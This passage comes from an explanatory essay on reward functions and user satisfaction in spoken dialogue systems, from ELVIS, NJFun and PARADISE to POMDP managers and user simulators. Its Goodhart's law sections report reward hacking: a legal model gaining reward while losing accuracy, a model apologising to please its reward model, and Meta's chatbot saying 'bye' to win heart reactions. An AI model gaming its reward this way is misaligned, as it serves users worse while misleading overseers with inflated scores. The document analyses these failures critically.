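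Suppose, with invented figures, that a caller has asked for Kim's messages and ELVIS lists them and starts reading the first. In 60 per cent of cases the caller finds the right message and moves to a later state worth 0.5. In 30 per cent the caller asks again and is back in the same state. The other 10 per cent give up, and the call ends with a reward of −1. If this is the best option in that state, each round of value iteration computes

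new value = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × old value + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2 + 0.3 × old value.

The value starts at 0, rises to 0.200, 0.260, 0.278 and 0.283 over successive rounds, and approaches 0.286. Walker stopped when a round changed the values by less than 5 per cent of the range of the calls' scores.

The callers who ask again don't affect the result, because the average outcome for the other 70 per cent is also 0.286 (0.2 / 0.7). When intermediate steps earn no reward, a delay matters only if it lowers the final score.

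The choice of state variables also matters, because if two options lead to the same next states equally often, the rule gives them the same value, even if callers like one much better. Walker kept the initiative style in the state for this reason, so that the two styles led to separate states through to the end of the call. The 18 states do not record how ELVIS had read or summarised messages, so those options could differ in value mainly by changing which state came next, for instance by helping more callers finish the first job.

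### What ELVIS learned

In the 1998 results, system initiative had a value of 0.249 after 108 calls, and mixed initiative had a value of −0.174. Starting to read the first message had a value of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for only listing the messages and 0.07 for listing them with instructions. Walker and colleagues reasoned that reading a message the caller may not want does little harm, because the caller can interrupt. Among the summaries, the one that suited the context had the highest value, 0.162.

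Fromer ran similar calculations on the same calls with the six-term reward. Fromer also tried giving a reward at every state as well as at the end, using a performance function refitted to measures the system logs for each state. System initiative was the best strategy every time, but the other results changed with the reward.

| Reward | Best way to read | Best way to summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, end of call only | Start reading the first message | By context |
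| Fromer, end of call only | Only list the messages | By context |
| Fromer, every state and end of call | Start reading the first until one job is done, then list with instructions | By sender and subject |
| Walker, 2000, end of call only | Start reading the first message | By sender and subject at first, then by context |

Some of these preferences were very slight. When the reward came only at the end, Fromer's values for listing and for reading the first message were 0.239 and 0.184 before the first job was done, and 0.220 and 0.217 after both were. The algorithm stopped when a round changed the values by less than 0.1, so gaps of this size mean little. Fromer considered the results with a reward at every state the most reliable because those values had settled more fully. But settled values can still favor the wrong choice if the reward is a poor measure of what callers want.

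The switch between ways of summarising in Walker's 2000 policy has a different weakness, because no caller experienced it during training. ELVIS kept to one way of summarising throughout each training call, and value iteration constructed the switch from the early parts of some calls and the later parts of others.

### The test on six new users

The policy Walker tested differed slightly from the learned one. The learned policy switched between summaries depending on how many of the experimenter's tasks the caller had finished, which a system in ordinary use would not know. Walker therefore used the summary by context throughout, together with system initiative and reading the first message. The learned values favoured the other summary only slightly at the start of a call.

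Six people who had never used ELVIS made 18 calls. Their average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training, a statistically significant difference (p = .047).

| | All training calls | Training calls with system initiative | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 27.5 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| Perceived task success | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
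| Rejections per utterance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Interruptions per call | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per call | 312 | 339 | 369 |

The training average comes from calls that used randomly chosen strategies, including ones the learner rejected. The test therefore shows an improvement over random choice, but not over a policy written by a good designer. The tested policy always used system initiative, so the training calls with system initiative are a closer comparison. Compared with those calls, the gain is 2.8 points instead of 4.2, and Walker does not report whether the smaller gain is significant.

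The reward formula also explains little of the gain. Recognition, which has the largest weight, was no better in the test than in training, and rejections were about the same. Interruptions, which lower the score, more than doubled, perhaps because ELVIS now always started reading a message that the caller might not want. Only perceived success improved, from 0.85 to 0.94. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which with a weight of 0.27 predicts an increase in satisfaction of only about 0.07 standard deviations.

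So most of the increase in ratings must have come from something outside the formula. The new policy may have improved the service in ways that the four measures don't capture, or the six test users may have been easier to please. In S = g(q, u), both the service q and the users u changed between training and test, and six people are too few for their differences to average out.

Walker acknowledges several other limits. All the users were novices, and Walker expected that their preferences, and therefore the performance function, might change as they gained experience. The folders held only a few messages. The experiment was also small enough that ordinary comparisons between versions might have been enough, but its main purpose was to test whether the method was feasible.

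Walker also explains that task completion would have been a poor reward for ELVIS because users could complete the tasks with any of the strategies. A learner rewarded for completion would have found no differences between the strategies.

### NJFun and a reward for objective success

NJFun, the guide to activities in New Jersey, had much more room to improve its task completion, because it completed only about half of its callers' tasks when it chose randomly among sensible actions. Singh and colleagues, including Walker, gave it a reward of 1 if it searched the database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. A program could calculate this reward from the system's log without asking the caller anything.

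Seven features defined NJFun's state, including the recogniser's confidence, how often the system had asked for the current item, and whether it had already had trouble in the call. These features gave 62 states, and in 42 of them the system could choose between two actions. The choices were about how open a question to ask and whether to confirm the answer. For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to a version that used the learned policy.

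That policy opened with "How may I help you?" and asked narrower questions if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold depended on the item, the type of question and whether the call had gone well so far. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted the complicated way it fell back to narrower questions.

| Measure | Training | Test | p |
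|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 52% | 64% | .059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | .029 |
| Recognition of the three items (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | .038 |
| Feedback: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 |
| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
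| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |

The increase in exact completion is just short of the usual threshold for significance, but the changes in the two related measures are significant, so the improvement is probably real. It is smaller than the learner's model predicted. The model gave the learned policy an expected reward of 0.534, which corresponds to a completion rate of about 77 per cent. Overestimates like this are common when the same data are used both to choose the best policy and to estimate its performance, because the chosen policy tends to have done well in those data partly by chance.

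Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five simpler ones of the kind designers used at the time. They used the training calls in which the random choices happened to match each policy, so they needed no new calls. The learned policy did better than all five, but each comparison rests on 5 to 15 calls per policy. The difference from the best of the five, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, was not significant.

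Task completion rose by 12 percentage points, but none of the five satisfaction ratings changed significantly, and three fell slightly. Callers' answers moved towards the middle of the scales, with fewer very good and very bad ratings than in training. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. One possibility is that training callers used a different random policy each time, so their calls varied more in quality, whereas all the test callers used the same policy.

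The gain in completion was also uneven. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent (p < .001) on the last four of the six tasks, when callers had some experience, but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on the first two, a change that was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy was slightly optimised for experienced users, because most of the training calls came from people who had already done two tasks. This is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of experience can't be separated from the effect of the task. In training, completion was lower on the later tasks than on the first two, which suggests that the later tasks were harder.

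### A reward learned before the system exists

ELVIS and NJFun both needed a working system and hundreds of calls before learning could begin. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) wanted to train a policy for a system that nobody had built yet, an in-car music player that could speak its search results or show them on a screen. They started with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person, the "wizard", plays the system.

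Six wizards served 21 German-speaking users, who were also driving in a simulator. A program deleted words from 40 per cent of the users' sentences before the wizards saw them, to imitate recognition errors. The wizards could present results as they liked and often did it badly. One user who asked for the song "Layla" got a list of 142 versions on the screen.

Rieser and Lemon then applied PARADISE to the users' questionnaires. Instead of a sum of many items they predicted "Task Ease", the average of two questions about whether the task was easy and the information easy to find. The regression gave

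Task Ease = −20.2 × dialogue length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × multimodal score.

Length is measured in turns. The multimodal score is a user rating, averaged over four questions about how the system presented its results. There would be no user to give that rating during training, so Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that predict it from the number of songs presented. The curve for lists on the screen peaks at about 15 songs, while the curve for spoken lists falls steadily and is negative from four songs upwards.

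The function explained only 14 per cent of the variance in Task Ease, compared with 39 per cent for ELVIS. Training then used about 20,000 dialogues with a user simulator built from the same experiment. The policy learned to keep asking questions until few enough songs matched, and then to read short lists aloud and display longer ones.

Seventeen people tested the learned policy and a comparison policy that copied the average wizard. Each person did 12 tasks while counting objects in a driving simulation, for a total of 204 dialogues. They typed their requests, so there were no speech recognition errors.

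| | Copy of the average wizard | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task Ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of the results | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Presentation on the screen | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Spoken presentation | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |
| Turns per dialogue | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Songs shown on the screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |

The ratings are on a seven-point scale, and all the differences in the table are statistically significant. The comparison is better evidence of improved service than the ELVIS test because the same people rated both policies, so differences between generous and strict raters affect both columns equally. The dialogues also became shorter and the lists more manageable, which are benefits in themselves for a driver, although performance on the driving task did not change.

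The comparison policy was a weak baseline, however. It followed the only clear rule that Rieser and Lemon could extract from the wizards' behaviour, which was to speak the results if there were fewer than four and show them on the screen otherwise. The rule set no upper limit on how many to show, and in one test dialogue the policy displayed 175 blues songs. The wizards with the best ratings had varied their behaviour most, which suggests that they were adapting to the situation, and averaging all six wizards removes that variation.

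A reward function with such a poor fit could still produce a better policy because learning depended mainly on the direction of the reward, which favoured shorter dialogues and shorter lists. The size of the reward was much less reliable. In one simulated dialogue, the curve for screen lists gave a single long list a value of about −2,151, although users had answered the underlying questions on a five-point scale. With real users, the average reward was −628 for the copied wizard and 38 for the learned policy, but Task Ease differed by 0.73 points.

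After the test, Rieser and Lemon fitted the reward function again for each policy, which Walker had not done for ELVIS. Longer dialogues still lowered Task Ease and better presentation still raised it. Task completion was no longer a predictor because users completed nearly all the tasks. The new functions were almost identical and explained about half of the variance, but they agreed poorly with the original one (R² = 0.22). Rieser and Lemon nevertheless describe the reward model as relatively stable.

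They also call its predictions accurate, with the fitted functions typically off by 15 per cent of the largest possible error for the learned policy and 18 per cent for the copied wizard. That is a modest improvement on guessing the average rating every time, which would be off by about 21 and 26 per cent, judging by the spread of the ratings in the test.

Another complication with the improved fit is that the multimodal score in the refitted functions came from the same questionnaire as Task Ease. A person who tends to give high marks would raise both, which may explain some of the apparent link between good presentation and an easy task.

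## What happens when a correlational satisfaction model is maximised

Walker fitted ELVIS's performance function to calls in which the system chose its strategies at random, then used the function to choose strategies for later calls. A function that predicts satisfaction well in the random calls can still lead to poor choices of strategy in later ones. Under Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for monetary policy in 1975, a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary data may stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure.

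The effect is easiest to see where researchers know the right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions, using a stand-in for correctness as the reward. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Satisfaction can be checked only against callers' own ratings, so a team that stops collecting them could miss a similar decline.

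### Why the prediction can fail

One cause is unexplained variance, which made up 61 per cent of the variance in satisfaction for ELVIS's formula. A caller's satisfaction is S = P + e, where P is the formula's prediction and e is everything else. Part of e is noise, such as the caller's mood, which averages out over many callers. But e also includes things that a policy can change and the formula doesn't measure, such as how tedious the prompts are. A learner that maximises P will choose a policy that raises P by 0.1 and lowers e by 0.3, even though this lowers satisfaction by 0.2. R² doesn't measure how much of the unexplained variance a policy can change, so a poor fit does not by itself make a reward useless, as Rieser and Lemon's in-car music player showed.

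A regression's coefficients may also not be causal effects. They describe which calls had higher ratings, not how ratings would change if a designer changed the calls. In the Communicator data, for example, longer system turns were correlated with higher satisfaction, so a learner rewarded by a function fitted to that data could raise its score by padding its prompts, which callers would probably dislike. Fromer's reward for ELVIS added points for system turns, so a learner free to word its own prompts could have gained by splitting one message into several short turns. Walker's random choice of strategies does not solve this problem. Although ELVIS chose the initiative style at random, recognition scores, rejections and interruptions also depended on the caller.

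Finally, a policy may leave the range of the training data. An optimiser tends to move towards extremes, where the researchers have few or no calls, so the formula's output depends mostly on the shape of the curve they chose. Rieser and Lemon's curve gave one long list of songs an enormous penalty, but this only exaggerated a real dislike of long lists. An equally large error in the other direction would have made the policy favour long lists.

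### The positive weight on rejections

ELVIS's formula has a weight of 0.15 on the share of rejections and 0.27 on perceived completion. Taken literally, this means that a rise of one standard deviation in rejections offsets a fall of 0.15 / 0.27 = 0.56 standard deviations in completion. Completion is a yes-or-no measure that averaged 0.85 in training, so its standard deviation is about 0.36 (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15), and 0.56 of that is 0.20. On this reading, a system could tell callers more often that it had not understood them, have 20 more callers in 100 report failure, and keep the same score.

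The literal reading assumes that the recognition score, MRS, stays the same while rejections rise. But Walker calculated MRS from the accuracy of understanding together with the number of rejections, so an extra rejection presumably lowers it. If one standard deviation more rejections lowers MRS by d standard deviations, the total effect on the score is

0.15 − 0.54d,

which is negative when d is above 0.28. Walker gives neither the exact formula for MRS nor the spread of the two measures, so d is unknown. Suppose that a rejected utterance counts as zero. Doubling the share of rejections from 5 to 10 per cent would then lower MRS from 0.82 to about 0.78. With invented standard deviations of 0.05 for rejections and 0.15 for MRS, d comes to about 0.29, and the two effects almost cancel.

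The positive weight may therefore offset part of the penalty that rejections incur through MRS, if a rejection lowers MRS as much as a complete misunderstanding does but callers mind it less. Callers plausibly do mind it less, since a system that admits it has not understood won't go on to read out the wrong message. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, likewise notes that misunderstandings can do more harm than false rejections, in which the system rejects something it had recognised correctly. But the formula gives false rejections, which only waste the caller's time, the same weight as rejections that prevent a mistake.

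*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a close parallel. A reward model for a language model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model apologised persistently because this raised its scores, and its training collapsed. ELVIS's rejections were also apologies, along the lines of "I'm sorry I didn't understand you".

### A formula that fits well and ranks wrongly

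An invented log from the train line shows how a model can fit satisfaction ratings well and still be a bad reward. In every call, the recogniser has low confidence in two of the caller's utterances. The system rejects some of these and guesses at the rest, always wrongly. Each caller's rating is 5, minus 0.5 for each rejection and 1.5 for each wrong guess, with a little noise. The log records rejections but not wrong guesses.

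| Rejections | Wrong guesses (not logged) | Ratings from four callers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

A regression on these twelve calls gives

Predicted rating = 2 + rejections

and explains 80 per cent of the variance, about twice as much as ELVIS's formula did. The team now uses it to choose between two new policies. Policy A asks narrower questions, so only one utterance is doubtful, and rejects that one. Policy B has a stricter confidence threshold. It rejects both doubtful utterances and also one that the recogniser had right.

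| | Rejections | Wrong guesses | Predicted rating | Average rating from callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Policy B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |

The formula predicts a rating two points higher for B than for A, but callers would rate A one point higher than B. Both predictions are wrong because the formula uses the number of rejections as a proxy for the number of wrong guesses. Every logged call with one rejection also had one wrong guess. A has the rejection without the wrong guess, so its prediction is 1.5 points too low. B has three rejections, more than any logged call. The formula adds a point for the third, as if it had replaced a wrong guess, but it prevents no wrong guess and lowers the caller's rating by half a point. B's prediction is therefore 1.5 points too high.

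Testing the formula on more calls from the same system would not reveal the fault, because those calls have the same link between rejections and wrong guesses. Recording the wrong guesses would not help either, because the two counts always add up to two, so no regression on this log can separate their effects. The team would need ratings of calls without this link, such as calls made with A or B.

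### How much harm ELVIS's reward could do

ELVIS's learner had few opportunities to exploit the formula. Walker had fixed how the system rejected an utterance, so the learner could change the number of rejections only indirectly, mainly through the choice of initiative. It chose system initiative, under which ELVIS rejected 4 per cent of utterances, compared with 8 per cent under mixed initiative. The positive weight on rejections favoured mixed initiative, but the much higher recognition score under system initiative (0.88 against 0.72) outweighed this.

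The callers' own ratings support that choice. Satisfaction averaged 28.9 in training calls with system initiative and 25.0 in those with mixed initiative. ELVIS picked the style at random, so this comparison is fair whether or not the formula is accurate.

The tested policy was also well within the range of the data. The two initiative styles, three ways of reading and three ways of summarising make 18 combinations, so a dozen or more of the 219 training calls had probably used the combination Walker later tested. Walker also ran the procedure only once before asking new callers for ratings. Six people are a small sample, but their ratings can reveal errors in the formula that a higher score on the formula can't.

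Further rounds without new ratings would have been riskier. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) used AI to refine promotional material against a model trained to predict customer engagement, then scored the results with a second model trained on separate data. The second model's score was 0.355 above that of the starting material after one round, 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three. These figures show overfitting to the first model, but they are weak evidence of customers' actual behaviour because the second score is also a prediction.

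Walker mentioned that if every term in the formula came from automatic measures, the system could calculate its own reward during a call and keep learning without asking anyone for a rating. That would have removed this protection, and a team doing it would need to refit the formula from time to time on calls made under the new policy. Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation*, asked whether a reward fitted to Wizard-of-Oz data is a valid estimate. When they later refitted the music player's reward, the new functions agreed poorly with the old one.

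### Heart reactions and engagement at Meta

Meta has since run a much larger experiment on its chatbot's users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies got one. The researchers oversampled these replies to make up a tenth of the million training examples.

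Across ten versions of the chatbot not directly optimised for hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then used the model as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts and assigned users to them at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

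| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in actual hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The optimised chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one case it answered a greeting with a farewell, and in another it repeatedly said "bye" to a user typing gibberish. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

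Farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts, though. If the extra farewells got hearts at the old rate, they would add only about 2 per cent, whereas Han and colleagues measured 28 per cent. Most of the rest may come from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

Unlike the formula in the train example, this model correctly predicted the direction of the users' response, since hearts did increase. But hearts became a worse guide to whether the chatbot was helping. The fall in helpfulness is somewhat uncertain because it was estimated by another learned model, trained on expert annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues also note that, with a limited training budget, optimising for hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness. Part of the 16 per cent may be improvement that the aggressive version missed.

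Another Meta team found a case in which the predicted improvement did not appear at all. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main part of the reward was a model that predicted which reply would be more engaging to trained annotators. To check a new version, the team calculated how often this reward model ranked its replies above the previous version's, then compared the two versions on real users for a week.

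The reward model preferred version 12's replies 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from the public, whereas successful versions usually scored 50 to 65 per cent. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. Among real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent, and the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05 per cent). Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They then treated any preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning, and the next three versions increased engagement again. This fits their explanation, although a single failure can't establish it. Engagement is also a commercial goal that may differ from satisfaction.

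### The choice of reward

Paek, a researcher at Microsoft, had raised a different objection to dialogue rewards in 2006. Designers usually subtracted a little for each turn and added or subtracted a large amount at the end, depending on whether the dialogue had succeeded. Paek called the reward perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method. A learned policy is very sensitive to it, yet designers almost always set it "by intuition, not data". Frampton and Lemon likewise found in their 2009 survey that most researchers had chosen the weights on completion and length in a fairly ad hoc way. El Asri (2012) still complained that there was no general framework for defining the reward.

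Paek also objected that the reward usually stays fixed while callers' aims differ. Someone buying a plane ticket wants a short call, but someone comparing prices for a holiday may be happy to talk for longer, so a penalty on every turn suits only the first caller. A high reward also does not guarantee that real users will like the system, and Paek wrote that researchers seldom had the time or resources for user studies, naming NJFun among the exceptions. Comparisons with hand-written policies could be unfair too when researchers scored both policies by the learner's reward, because nobody had tuned the hand-written policy to maximise it.

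PARADISE partly addresses this criticism because it derives its weights from users' ratings rather than a designer's intuition. But designers still choose the survey questions and the candidate measures, and a weight estimated from data can be wrong when used as a reward, as in the train example. Most designers relying on intuition would have avoided rewarding a system for rejecting what callers say.

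Rewarding ELVIS for task success alone would have been simpler. Walker argued that success did not distinguish the strategies, and the training data largely support this. Perceived completion was 87 per cent with system initiative and 80 per cent with mixed initiative, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of this size, whereas satisfaction differed by nearly four points on the questionnaire.

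That is a good argument for including something besides success in the reward, but it need not be a regression. Nearly every training call came with a satisfaction score, and ELVIS had chosen its strategies at random, so Walker could have used the scores themselves as the reward and avoided misleading coefficients. But the scores are noisy, which matters with only 219 calls. A formula smooths out some of the differences between generous and strict raters, but it also introduces any errors in its weights.

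*Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008), published two years after Paek's paper, critically assessed what these methods could offer companies that sell dialogue systems. Pieraccini had helped to introduce the decision-process approach in 1997. Vaht summarises their case in seminar slides of the same title. Customers expect a system to behave exactly as specified, but to correct one action in a learned policy, a developer may have to adjust the reward without knowing what else will change. The slides recommend leaving the overall design to developers and using learning for smaller jobs, such as choosing between competing prompts. This would also limit what a learner could do with a faulty reward, much as Walker's short list of strategies did in ELVIS.

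*From research to industry*, an article by the French telephone company Orange, reports that commercial developers kept choosing simple systems they could read and maintain, even though reinforcement learning had been able to halve the number of failed dialogues.

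## Rewards and simulated users in POMDP dialogue managers

The policies learned for ELVIS and NJFun treated the state of a call as known. If a caller to the train line says "Sutton" and the recogniser returns "Luton", with "Sutton" as a close second, such a system records Luton, perhaps marked as low confidence, and drops Sutton. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, calls recognition errors ubiquitous and impossible to detect reliably, so the state of the conversation is never certain.

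In a POMDP, the policy chooses an action based on the probabilities of all the possible states, together called the belief state, instead of a single best guess. Young et al. trace the first uses of POMDPs in dialogue to Roy et al. (2000) and Zhang et al. (2001).

### Updating the belief state

After each turn, the system recalculates the probabilities:

b′(s′) = η P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

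Here a is the system's last action, o is what the recogniser returned, b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. The sum predicts the next state before o is taken into account. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states in which the recogniser was likely to return o, and η scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a caller is at first equally likely to want Luton or Sutton, and won't change destination during the call. The system asks "Which city?" and the recogniser returns "Luton". Suppose it does this for 60 per cent of callers who want Luton and 30 per cent of those who want Sutton.

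| Destination | Old belief | Chance of "Luton" from the recogniser | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luton | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Sutton | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.45, so η is 1 / 0.45. If the system now asks "Did you say Luton?" and the recogniser returns "no", which it gets right 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives Luton 0.18 and Sutton 0.82. The system can then move on to Sutton, whereas one that had kept only "Luton" would have to ask for the city again. Young and colleagues add that when a caller keeps repeating a word, belief in the right value rises as long as that value keeps appearing in the recogniser's list of hypotheses, even if it isn't at the top.

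### From two cities to a working system

In a real system the state covers the user's goal, what the user has just said and the history of the call. Even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, and as many actions and observations, so exact calculation is infeasible. In 2009, Frampton and Lemon still gave this as the reason few people used POMDPs.

In one remedy, which Williams and Young used in 2005, the system tracks its beliefs in full, but the policy works in a much smaller "summary space", with features such as the probability of the most likely goal. The policy picks a type of action, such as "confirm", and a simple rule fills in the details, usually using the most likely value.

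The Hidden Information State (HIS) system from Cambridge also reduced the computation needed for the belief update. As Young, Schatzmann and colleagues describe in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, it groups states into partitions and treats all the goals in a partition as equally likely. On the train line, one partition would at first hold every destination. When the recogniser returned "Luton", the partition would split into "Luton" and "anywhere else", leaving two probabilities to update instead of hundreds. Another Cambridge system, BUDS (Bayesian Update of Dialogue State), keeps separate probabilities for each slot, such as the area and the type of food.

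Young and colleagues reproduce a comparison that separates the benefit of tracking beliefs from the benefit of learning. Simulated users asked three dialogue managers for tourist information. A conventional hand-written manager did as well as BUDS when there were few recognition errors, but with more errors BUDS did clearly better even with a hand-written policy, and better still with a learned one. There is also some evidence from real callers, since POMDP systems in a live bus information service in Pittsburgh had higher success rates than the conventional system at the same word error rates.

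Learning a policy still typically took around 100,000 dialogues. Gasic, Jurcicek and colleagues, in *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers* (2010), reduced this number by estimating the value of an action, Q(b, a), with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve through scattered points and estimates how uncertain the curve is at each place. A function called a kernel specifies how similar two situations are. If confirming the city worked well when the belief in it was 0.65, the estimated value of confirming at 0.70 also rises, even without any calls at 0.70.

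The learning algorithm built on this, GP-SARSA, can also use the uncertainty to choose which action to try next. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues had the system draw a random value for each action from its estimated distribution and take the action with the highest draw. If one action has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 8 with a standard deviation of 4, the system would try the second about 31 per cent of the time, because it may turn out to be better. It would almost never try an action with a value of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. When the callers are people, this spares them most of the actions already known to be bad.

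### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

Most of these systems did not learn from measured satisfaction. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, give the reward for a whole dialogue as

R = 20 × success − N

where success is 1 or 0 and N is the number of turns. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, use the same figures and call them arbitrary.

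Given these two numbers, an extra turn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or five percentage points. In the example above, with Luton at 0.67, reading out the Luton trains at once succeeds two times in three and is worth 13.3 points. Asking "Did you say Luton?" and acting on the answer succeeds nine times in ten, which is worth 18 points, or 17 after the extra turn, so the system asks. The deduction for asking is one point however much the question irritates the user.

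Young and colleagues explain why satisfaction was dropped as the reward. They write that it is usually the ultimate goal, but that it is hard to measure and really only makes sense for real users with real needs, not for paid subjects with invented tasks. They also observe that task success and dialogue length are typically the most important predictors of satisfaction in PARADISE. The usual reward thus keeps these two variables but not PARADISE's fitted weights.

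The study cited for the link between success and satisfaction, Williams and Young's *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (2004), is older than most of these systems. Williams and Young recorded 144 conversations between pairs of people. One person played a tourist with a task, such as finding a suitable hotel. The other had information about a fictitious town and saw the tourist's words only as text on a screen, after a typist had transcribed them and a program had added recognition errors. Afterwards the tourists said how far they had completed the task and how satisfied they were, and Williams and Young ran PARADISE regressions on the answers.

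| Conversations | Measure of success | Predictors of satisfaction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Tourist's own report | Success | 52% |
| All | Graded against the task | Length (−0.49), success (0.38) | 24% |
| About 60% word errors | Graded against the task | Success | 40% |
| About 41% word errors | Graded against the task | Share of turns the helper could make nothing of | 16% |
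| About 28% word errors | Graded against the task | Length | 28% |

Satisfaction was closely related to the tourists' own judgement of success, but much less closely to success graded against the task, which is the kind used as the reward in simulation. When about a quarter of the words were wrong, as was the case for many telephone systems, graded success was not among the predictors of satisfaction. Part of the stronger link may also come from users rating both their satisfaction and their success generously, as with the in-car music player. Williams and Young warn that the tourists could not check whether the information they received was correct, so their answers may rest on a false impression of success. They say it isn't clear which measure of completion is appropriate.

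The study therefore gives some support for including both success and length in a reward, but not for the values 20 and 1. It also gives little reason to expect that callers will be happier with a policy that has more objective successes.

### The agenda-based user simulator

Researchers could not recruit people for 100,000 practice calls, so they turned to user simulators. The agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues published in 2007 became the standard at Cambridge. It starts by drawing a random goal from the system's database. In their example, the user wants the name, address and phone number of a bar in the centre of town that serves beer.

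The simulator turns this goal into an agenda, a stack of things still to say. Every condition becomes a statement, every missing piece of information becomes a question, and a goodbye goes at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes a random but usually small number of items off the top, and that number determines how much initiative the simulated user shows.

The system's replies add to the stack. In the example, the system mistakenly suggests a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator adds a statement to the stack that the place should be cheap, then puts a correction about the beer on top. It delivers the correction first and leaves the price for the next turn. When the system names a bar and its street, the simulator deletes the questions about name and address, asks for the phone number and then says goodbye.

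The user simulator and the dialogue manager exchange codes called dialogue acts, such as inform(area = central), rather than speech. An error model garbles the user's codes and attaches confidence scores, to imitate a speech recogniser. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues set their error model to produce lists of ten hypotheses, with the correct one missing 15 per cent of the time. At the end of the dialogue, the simulator compares the outcome with the goal it generated and calculates the reward.

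At first, Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand. Average reward levelled off at about 14 points after roughly 25,000 simulated dialogues. Forty people then tested the learned policy in 160 calls. About 30 per cent of their words were misrecognised, but they got a correct recommendation in 145 of the calls. That is a good result for a policy trained only on simulated users, although the test included no other policy for comparison.

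Later agenda-based simulators took their probabilities from recorded dialogues. This is difficult because recordings don't show what was on a caller's agenda. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young estimate that an unrestricted model of how the agenda changes would have about 10⁵⁰ parameters. They cut this to 400 by grouping similar situations and responses. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gasic and colleagues added random decision points and fitted them to data from real users.

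### What the simulated user lacks

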